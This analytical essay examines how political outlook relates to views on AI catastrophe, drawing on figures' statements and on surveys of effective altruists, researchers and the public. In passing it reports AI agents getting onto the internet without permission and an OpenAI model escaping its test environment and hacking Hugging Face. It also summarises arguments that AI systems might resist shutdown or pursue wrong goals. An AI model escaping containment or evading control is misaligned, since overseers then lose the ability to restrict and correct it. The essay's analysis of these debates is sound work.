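If politics distorts judgments about AI catastrophe, the direction is much harder to identify than in social psychology, where it is usually clear. A left-leaning psychologist, for example, has an obvious reason to welcome evidence that conservatives are prejudiced. On AI, libertarians, progressives, conservative populists and centrist liberals have each produced a well-known argument for concern and another for dismissal, and the two often start from the same value.

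### Libertarians

Libertarians distrust state power and expect markets to correct mistakes. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, used these beliefs to make the most famous case for dismissing fears of AI catastrophe. In a June 2023 essay, he called the idea that AI would develop motives to kill people a "superstitious handwave", arguing that AI is code that people own and control. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. Both texts are now dated, because Andreessen was writing about chatbots that answered one prompt at a time. His claim that AI has no goals is less reassuring about agents that pursue a task for hours.

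David Sacks, another venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's "AI czar", makes the leading argument of this kind today. He accuses AI companies of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules that govern their industry to their own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported an early version, in which Sacks blamed the AI company Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

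Sacks repeated the charge after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for federal legislation on 30 November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the plan as requiring companies to assess their risks, accept independent audits and resident evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The plan would also let the government block training or releases. Sacks replied that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

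Sacks's economic argument is sound but incomplete. If compliance costs 5 million dollars a year, a laboratory with revenue of 10 billion dollars would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of 10 million would spend half. Congress could exempt small developers, and Amodei's plan is mainly about the laboratories that build the most capable models. But VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. If those advocates are right, an exemption would leave some risky models unregulated. Without one, small companies would bear the costs Sacks describes.

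Sacks also says that companies that want a slower race can simply slow themselves down, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). The usual reply is that two laboratories may both want to slow down but keep racing, because a laboratory that slows alone loses customers and staff to the other. Amodei makes this point when he says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, so a company can slow down a little on its own, but that is much less than Amodei is asking for.

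Even if the charge of capture is true, it is little evidence about the risk. Suppose warnings are so good for business that Anthropic would issue them with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the danger is real. Its warnings then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they give an outsider no evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. This reasoning does not apply to warnings from people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that Sacks himself allowed in March 2026 that Anthropic's motives might be ideological rather than commercial. If so, Anthropic's warnings are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

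Sacks also disputes the risk. In an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he called AI "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe that supposedly requires government intervention although there is "very little evidence to support it". In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic". But in the Fox interview he also compared one of Anthropic's models to a cyber weapon and said he was open to evidence of a real problem.

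Some of the people most convinced that catastrophe is coming also have libertarian sympathies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, has called himself a "small-l libertarian". He co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Problem* argues that AI will keep improving past the human level, that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in every field) would very probably pursue goals, and that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. He and his co-authors expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction.

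That argument doesn't depend on a view of markets or governments, so a libertarian can accept all of it. But it should change how a libertarian thinks about regulation. Markets correct mistakes because customers leave, courts award damages and other companies learn from the failure. Nobody can sue or learn after an extinction, so companies have too little reason to spend money on preventing one. A libertarian can also object that the companies are imposing a deadly risk on people who never agreed to it.

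Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent commentator on AI, combines these views in practice. He founded a group that campaigns to repeal the Jones Act, a law restricting shipping between American ports, and he writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

### Progressives

Many progressives see large technology companies as the main danger and suspect that talk of extinction serves those companies' interests. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause developing more powerful systems for six months. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues answered that this focus on hypothetical risks "ignores the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today", such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

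Later critics explain how the companies benefit. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, "the argument to end all arguments". Its reason is that companies constantly promise AGI is near, use the promise to attract investors, and imply that if one company does not build it, another will. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) adds that technology leaders present themselves as the only people who can keep the world safe from their own creations. On this view, warning that a product could end the world advertises how powerful it is.

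The suspicion also exists outside the left. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for the business magazine *Fortune*, Messer (2026) insists that humanity's death is not coming and that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". Unlike most progressive critics, he expects a magical age instead.

Other progressives share this distrust but have reached the opposite conclusion. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office, Sanders says humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Casar complains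 that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would monitor the most capable systems and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

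Sanders treats the companies' warnings as admissions, whereas AI Now treats similar claims as a sales pitch. A statement against the speaker's interest is usually more credible than one that helps the speaker, so it matters a great deal which kind a warning is. A chief executive's statement that the company does not fully understand its own product could frighten customers, impress investors, or do both. An outsider can avoid this problem by using evidence that does not depend on the companies' honesty. The press release cites some evidence of this kind, including messages that investigators found after more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission.

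The charge that extinction talk hides present harms is easier to test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments in which Americans and Britons read about catastrophic AI risks. The readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public attention, so companies might still use distant dangers to distract legislators. Sanders, at least, has raised both concerns together. In March 2026 he drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt the construction of data centers, a common local grievance. The bill's list of findings opens with experts' warnings of catastrophe.

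Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept part of each progressive argument. They suspect the heads of AI companies may have self-serving reasons for calling for a slowdown, but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. These views are consistent because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

### Conservative populists

Conservative populists resent powerful institutions that answer to nobody, and they want the country to be strong. For AI these aims can conflict.

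The second supports dismissing the risk, or at least developing AI quickly. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Trump went further in September 2026. According to Basu, he blamed the latest safety warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said "Whoever wins AI wins."

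If the country that builds superintelligence first will control it, as Trump's slogan assumes, the United States has good reason to build it before China does. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the first country to build one gains nothing and may be its first victim. These two possibilities call for opposite policies, and patriotism doesn't help people work out which is true.

Fear of unaccountable companies makes some populists more concerned about AI. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed a "Pro-Human" declaration in March 2026, alongside labour unions, evangelical leaders and the left-wing activist Ralph Nader. In Hardin's announcement of the declaration, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project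 to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature, which many religious conservatives regard as an attack on human dignity.

That objection would apply even if AI were certain never to kill anyone, so conservatives can share it without expecting AI catastrophe. Other conservatives explicitly discuss the danger of catastrophe. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is investigating AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was then the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, said Amodei's September warning had persuaded him that "we must slow down development".

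Rogers may be unusual in trusting a technology executive's word. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals rated messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible.

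This suggests that the conservatives had doubted the messengers more than the danger. But the groups were small, and the firm was looking for messages that would win support for regulation. It also changed the script in other ways between rounds, such as openly acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the hacking story may not explain the whole effect. A story can also persuade people without being good evidence that AI could cause extinction.

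### Centrist liberals and the missing quadrant

Centrist liberals tend to answer a new danger with expert testing, reporting requirements and an agency to enforce them. They can support this without thinking catastrophe is probable, because if a test costs little and the harm would be enormous, even a small chance of catching it can justify the test. Timothy Noah makes a version of the liberal case in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (*The New Republic*, 2026). He calls Trump "a fool" for opposing regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. So a liberal who favours regulation can share some of Sacks's worry about capture.

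Sacks calls the agency that liberals want "a DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicts long waits for approval. Fortune (2026) answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Fortune's comparison is fair, but regulators in those industries usually know which failures to test for. Tests of AI will falsely reassure people if the dangerous behaviour appears only outside the test.

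Faith in institutions can also make people less worried about AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually as people and organisations adapted to them. They rejected both utopian and dystopian forecasts because those forecasts treat AI almost as a separate species.

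Kapoor and Narayanan have since developed the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which classifies people's views by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects.

| | Neglects the bottlenecks | Takes the bottlenecks seriously |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Technological determinism, which many heads of AI companies share with some of their strongest critics | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan |
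| **Does not** | — | Defence of existing professions and rules as fixed points |

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A defender of existing institutions replies that drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

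They fit neither camp in the dispute over AI catastrophe. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. Unlike the dismissal camp, they also want action now. But they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will, and they consider alignment only one defence among many. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. As evidence that AI can't yet fully automate research, they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

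The concern camp can object that bottlenecks mostly slow people who need permission. A new drug has to wait for regulators, but an AI system that breaks into other companies' computers does not. Kapoor and colleagues propose strengthening the defences, which would work against many attackers but might fail against one far more capable than the defenders.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each major claim about superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and scale. Someone can agree that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this will happen within a few years. He also thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the people making these claims as charlatans, because many of them are very well informed.

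### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its stated aim was to publicize the growing number of experts and public figures who oppose a rush to superintelligence. In *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of likely American voters, 69 percent agreed with nearly the same wording.

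The signatories' politics varied widely. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) lists Bannon and Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did Mike Mullen, America's top military officer under presidents of both parties. The Future of Life Institute counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, among the signatories.

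Under Miller's test, a consensus counts for more when it crosses political lines, and a shared ideology cannot explain why Bannon and Rice agree. But the statement is weaker evidence about AI catastrophe than the list of names suggests. Its preamble mentions concerns ranging from unemployment and lost freedoms to extinction, and a person could sign because of any one of them. One signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, complained about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertisements. O'Brien also reports that the organisers recruited Bannon and Beck to try to appeal to Trump's supporters. Both men may be sincere, but the political range of the signatories partly reflects this strategy. The Pro-Human declaration adds little evidence, because the same institute promoted it and several of the same people endorsed it.

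The signatories also disagreed about what they were asking for. Reports described the statement as a call for a ban, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

### Opposing a law without dismissing the risk

A person who believes that AI could cause human extinction may still oppose the Sanders–Casar bill, for example because of its scope. The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The summary's definition might cover models already on sale, and someone who expects catastrophe from much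 more capable systems could reasonably want a narrower ban.

Another objection to the bill is that it might not work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, argued in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that the bill would help China "without eliminating the underlying risks". People can make this objection however great or small they think the danger is. House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise rejected an emergency moratorium but told NBC that he would recall the House to vote on AI if "we had the solution".

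People who don't worry about catastrophe can also support AI safety laws. In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants supported six safety policies, including government tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States placed on itself, but most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Counting a law's supporters and opponents is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people do and don't worry about catastrophe.

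### Which commitments predict a conclusion

Broad political outlook seems a poor predictor of a prominent person's view of the risk. Trump and Hawley belong to the same party, Sanders and the AI Now Institute distrust the same companies, and Andreessen and Yudkowsky both have libertarian sympathies, yet each pair disagrees about the risk. Outlook is a better predictor of whom people blame and which remedies they prefer. Progressives propose a federal agency more readily than libertarians do, and conservatives worry more about China.

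The commitments that do predict a view of AI risk already contain a claim about AI. Someone who believes that technology nearly always makes life better, and that people will keep control of whatever they build, has accepted most of the case for dismissing the risk before looking at the evidence. Someone who believes that companies in a race will ignore any danger has accepted a large part of the case for concern. Such beliefs often come with a political identity, but they are factual claims that evidence about AI systems and the companies that make them can support or weaken.

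These examples don't show how common each combination is. A few libertarians expect catastrophe, but nine out of ten might still dismiss the risk. Famous advocates are also an unrepresentative sample, because journalists notice people who surprise them.

The range of views makes it harder to correct for bias, because knowing that an AI researcher is a progressive doesn't tell a reader whether to suspect the researcher of exaggerating the risk or playing it down. Opponents can also share an assumption that has little to do with party. Kapoor and colleagues were surprised to find that some of the industry's fiercest critics agree with its executives that superintelligence would remove every obstacle to transforming society. If that assumption is wrong, adding Republicans to a group of worried Democrats may not expose the error, because the Republicans may believe it too.

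## The politics of AI researchers and AI safety communities

An outsider who relies on expert agreement about AI catastrophe is mostly relying on three groups. Effective altruists belong to a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The third group, which is much larger, is AI researchers with no special interest in the technology's dangers. There are good figures on the politics of effective altruists, rough ones for alignment researchers and almost none for AI researchers at large.

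### How far left effective altruists lean

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveys effective altruists every year or two. The most quoted political figure comes from its *EA Survey 2022*, which 3,567 people completed in November and December of that year. The survey put 76.6 percent of them on the left (36.8 percent called themselves left and 39.8 percent centre-left) and 2.9 percent on the right. Respondents were slightly further left than in 2019.

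By the 2024 wave, which had 2,078 respondents, the share leaning left had fallen from 76.6 percent to 70 percent. Another 11.9 percent were in the centre, 7.3 percent were libertarians and 4.5 percent leaned right. One member suggested that left-wingers had quit over the movement's recent scandals. Rethink Priorities checked this by following people who had answered in both years. Of the 520 who were left or centre-left in 2022, 52 had moved out of the left by 2024, mostly to the centre. A loss of one in ten would take 76.6 percent down to about 69 percent, so changes of mind could explain nearly all of the drop. Left-wingers were also no more likely than centrists to be missing from the later survey. People on the right may have been more likely to be missing, since 67 of 79 didn't reappear, though some of them may have answered without identifying themselves.

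Effective altruists' youth and high level of education explain only a little of their lean to the left. Among American effective altruists surveyed in 2022, people on the left outnumbered people on the right by about 37 to 1. Among all Americans under 30, about 34 percent are liberal and 23 percent conservative, and the gap is similarly modest among people with postgraduate degrees.

"Left" may also misrepresent what these people believe. Most live outside the United States, and the word covers different policies in other countries. Some members argue that the movement's real outlook is a technocratic liberalism that favors markets, free trade and gradual reform by experts. If so, many of its left-wingers have little in common with the progressives who see AI companies as the main danger. Nobody knows the movement's true makeup, so nobody can check how well the survey represents it. Still,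 conservatives are about as rare in these figures as in the 2012 survey of social psychologists.

### Whether the left-wingers among them worry more

A movement can lean left and worry about AI without its politics causing the worry. If politics were responsible, left-wing effective altruists should differ from the rest in how much they worry about AI. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* offers a test because it used politics, gender, diet, group membership and other traits to predict how highly people ranked each cause. It listed the associations that were roughly twofold or larger.

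People outside the left and centre-left were 2.8 times less likely to prioritise climate change. The listed predictors of prioritising AI risk did not include political leaning. They did include membership of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early argument about AI catastrophe took place. Members had 2.5 times the odds of making AI risk a top priority, and people who had found the movement through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had 1.9 times the odds.

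The absence of an AI result is informative because the same questions, put to the same people, did detect a political divide on climate change, where one would expect it. But a political effect on AI risk of, say, one and a half times could have existed without being listed. The comparison also put libertarians, centrists and conservatives into a single group, so if libertarians worried more than the left and conservatives worried less, the two differences would have partly cancelled out. The models explained only 2 to 11 percent of the variation in how people ranked causes.

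Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* used age, gender, ethnicity, student status, country, year of joining and level of engagement to predict the priorities of the 2022 respondents. It left out politics, as did the equivalent analysis for 2024. Both surveys asked about politics as well as causes, so Rethink Priorities already has the data for a much better test than the one from 2019.

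Elsey and Moss found that AI risk was the top priority, on average, among respondents who were highly engaged with the movement, while the less engaged gave more weight to global poverty and climate change. In the 2019 survey, 42 percent said their main cause had changed since they joined. Most of these had moved away from global poverty, and most had moved towards reducing risks to humanity's long-term future, a category that includes AI.

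So a common path was to join a movement against poverty and end up worried about AI. Newcomers may have met good arguments or adopted the opinions of people they admired, or those who weren't persuaded may have lost interest and left. None of these explanations requires left-wing politics, but they suggest that a shared community, with its own forum, funders and career advisers, is a bigger threat to evidential independence than voting the same way.

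### Alignment researchers

The best available figures on alignment researchers come from AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself. In 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* says the company gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. It recruited nearly all the participants by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

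| Group | Year | Respondents | Left or progressive | Right or conservative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective altruists (Rethink Priorities) | 2022 | 3,567 | 76.6% | 2.9% |
| Effective altruists (Rethink Priorities) | 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 4.5% |
| Effective altruists (AE Studio) | 2024 | about 250 | about 80% | 2 people |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | 2024 | about 125 | about 55% | 4 people |

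On these numbers, alignment researchers are not politically homogeneous. More than 40 percent were neither progressive nor conservative, and many wrote in their own label. But the field lacks conservatives, so conservative objections to its assumptions might go unheard, though libertarian ones probably would not.

The reliability of the 55 percent figure depends on who answered the survey. One participant commented under the post that it had circulated on the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. They had filled it in largely to earn the camp the 40 dollars, and doubted whether "alignment researcher" was the right description. Participants chose the camp as their charity more often than any other. Another critic expected the sample to be mostly junior people with time to spare.

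AE Studio answered that only 7 of the 124 participants had said they were involved with the camp, that about 80 percent had funding for their work, and that about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. It also listed the participants' employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One participant was enough to put an employer on that list, so the list is weak evidence that the survey reached more than a few people at the large laboratories. The other figures are more reassuring, although the sample could still have been mostly junior.

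Seniority seems to affect answers to political questions. The participant from the camp's Slack channel found in the data that about 55 percent of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75 percent of those who had not. Given that gap, the share of progressives might also differ between the two groups.

David Moss of Rethink Priorities also objected to the sample of effective altruists, who AE Studio had reported considered AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. Moss replied that in his own much larger surveys, people who worked for the movement's organisations put AI risk and biosecurity first. AE Studio's Cameron Berg pointed out that the surveys' questions differed, since a person can call every cause promising but cannot give every cause the most money. Moss has the stronger argument,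 because he could show the same pattern for several definitions of an active member. The two surveys' results on effective altruists' politics are roughly the same, however, which is some reassurance about AE Studio's method, though there is no second survey to check its figure for alignment researchers.

AE Studio's questionnaire also measured political values directly, with a liberty scale. High scorers resist government control and defend the right to personal wealth. Alignment researchers scored higher than effective altruists did. AE Studio then trained a program to predict, from personality and moral values, which alignment researchers supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown. The liberty score was the most useful predictor.

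This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that political values influence what alignment researchers think, but it concerns their views on a policy. It doesn't show whether people who value liberty rate the danger higher or lower than their colleagues do. More than 60 percent of the sample still supported a slowdown.

The surveys asked people to guess their community's opinions as well as give their own, and the guesses were often wrong. Most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. Effective altruists overestimated how promising other members found work on AI risk. If respondents had simply repeated what they took to be the group's opinion, they would have given the same answer to both questions. Their answers differed, which suggests that they were not just conforming, at least when answering anonymously.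 They could still have picked up the same assumptions from the same forums without noticing.

### AI researchers at large

The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues carried out for the research group AI Impacts, covered thousands of people who had published at leading conferences. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that roughly 40 percent of respondents saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Grace and colleagues' report doesn't relate these answers to respondents' politics.

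Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers about their politics in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they drew names at random from a list of authors that Grace's team had compiled. Their invitations reached 9,407 people, of whom 582 (6.2 percent) took part. This rate is low, but the invitation said only that the survey was about AI, and participants received the equivalent of $50. People with strong views on the topic therefore had less chance to select themselves than in a survey advertised on a forum.

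The team ran exploratory analyses of whether political views, age, gender, religiosity and use of AI predicted the answers, but put them in the supplement and drew no conclusions from them in the paper. Even a clear political result would be only indirect evidence about views of AI catastrophe, because the questions were about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel. For example, 46 percent of the researchers agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experience, and 25 percent disagreed. Someone who expects any sufficiently advanced AI to kill everyone, whether or not it feels anything, could reasonably disagree with that statement.

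The answers on government are slightly more relevant, since they partly reflect how people feel about the state controlling AI research. Two-thirds of the researchers opposed an outright ban on AI with subjective experience, and 78 percent rejected the idea that governments should never regulate it. Forty-one percent agreed that governments should regulate it immediately, and 40 percent disagreed. But Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether supporters of regulation wanted to protect people from AI or AI from people.

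Shared politics doesn't seem to have produced a consensus among AI researchers, who split evenly on immediate regulation. This inference doesn't require knowing how many of them lean left or right. If they are politically mixed, they have no common outlook that could bias them all in the same direction. If they lean as far left as effective altruists do, their common outlook did not lead them to agree about regulation, where one would expect politics to show up first. The evidence is only suggestive, because researchers might split on regulating machines that feel and still agree about regulating dangerous ones.

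### Familiarity with the arguments

Experts might also disagree about AI catastrophe because only some of them know the arguments. Field emailed a survey to about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Participants rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

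Participants' answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. The clusters overlapped, though. Seventy-seven percent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about 20 percent must have agreed with both.

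The experts who knew less about AI safety were also less concerned. Among participants, 63 percent had never come across the term "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Participants also differed in how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well, 15 percent thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

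Field suggests that some experts dismiss the risk because they haven't met the research on it, not because they disagree with it. The evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. There seem to have been only about seven of them, since every average Field reports for the group is a multiple of one-seventh. On average, they rated "catastrophic risks are overstated" at 1.57 out of 5, while academics rated it at 3.27. A few people who know all the terms and worry a great deal could account for much of such a weak correlation.

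The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field's survey tested whether reading changes opinions by giving each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. In one, Stuart Russell explained why AI might pursue the wrong goals. Another was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions barely moved, and the texts didn't differ significantly in their effect. If unfamiliarity were the main reason people weren't worried, a clear explanation from a leading expert should have changed their opinions at least somewhat. But five minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a literature, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

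A sceptic could argue that people worry about AI because they are less familiar with how it works, since the most concerned participants knew slightly less than the others about machine learning itself. The data support that explanation about as well as Field's.

Field didn't ask about politics, so the survey can't show whether familiarity or politics better predicts concern. The two may be hard to separate. Someone who spends a year among effective altruists will learn what instrumental convergence means, hear many arguments for concern, and make mostly left-leaning friends. To tell these influences apart, a survey would have to compare people who know the arguments equally well but have different politics. The public statements of politicians and investors suggested that a person's view of the risk depends heavily on what they think an AI system is, and for now Field's two clusters fit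 that explanation.

### The politics of expert sceptics

The largest gap in the evidence is the politics of experts who dismiss AI catastrophe. AE Studio asked about politics but surveyed communities in which concern is common. Field surveyed many sceptics but didn't ask about their politics. Dreksler and colleagues must have surveyed some sceptics too, but they asked only about politics and not about catastrophe.

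Even perfect figures on the politics of experts concerned about AI risk would be hard to interpret without comparable figures for sceptics. Suppose that 75 of every 100 concerned experts lean left. If the same is true of sceptical experts, political leaning cannot explain why the two camps disagree. But if only 40 of every 100 sceptics lean left, there would be a strong political divide: in a group with equal numbers from each camp, 65 percent of the left-leaning experts would be concerned, compared with 29 percent of the others. Existing surveys are compatible with either case, and also with sceptics leaning further left than concerned experts.

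Other records fill little of this gap. LessWrong has surveyed its readers' politics, but most of those readers are not researchers. Donation records for AI company staff don't include donors' views on AI risk. A researcher would have to match the donors' names to signatures on public statements about AI, much as Jelveh and colleagues matched economists' donations to petitions. Even that would miss most sceptics, because people who think a danger is imaginary seldom sign anything about it.

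## Whether the public's fear of AI catastrophe follows party lines

Pollsters have recorded the public's politics alongside their fear of AI catastrophe, which no survey of experts has properly done. In April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned.

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that year, compared with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives in September 2026. The gap comes almost entirely from the increase among liberals, since the conservative share barely changed, although some conservatives may have become more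 worried while others became less so.

Liberals and conservatives still overlap a lot despite the 17-point gap. In a group with equal numbers of each, guessing that every liberal was concerned and every conservative was not would be right for 61 percent of the liberals and 56 percent of the conservatives. That is 58.5 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The trend was different for worry about AI in general. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021, when 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans were still more worried in 2023, by 59 percent to 46 percent. By June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans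 and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

Other surveys from 2025 also found that the parties were close. Tech Brew (2025) lists three, and Clearer Thinking found in October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Pew repeated its question in June 2026 and found that 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited. Its report, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), breaks the answers down by age rather than party.

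### How the question changes the gap

The gap between the parties ranges from almost nothing to about 25 points, depending on the question. One of the smallest gaps comes from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. It first described AI with examples ranging from photo apps to military programs, and did not mention extinction.

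Several 2026 polls give figures by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a survey of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took part in both. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers trust in the government and in AI companies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* on how serious people think AI's risks are. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

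| Answer | Source | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is risky for society (top two of five answers) | Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | 48.7% | 47.0% | 2 |
| AI will be bad for the US over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
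| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
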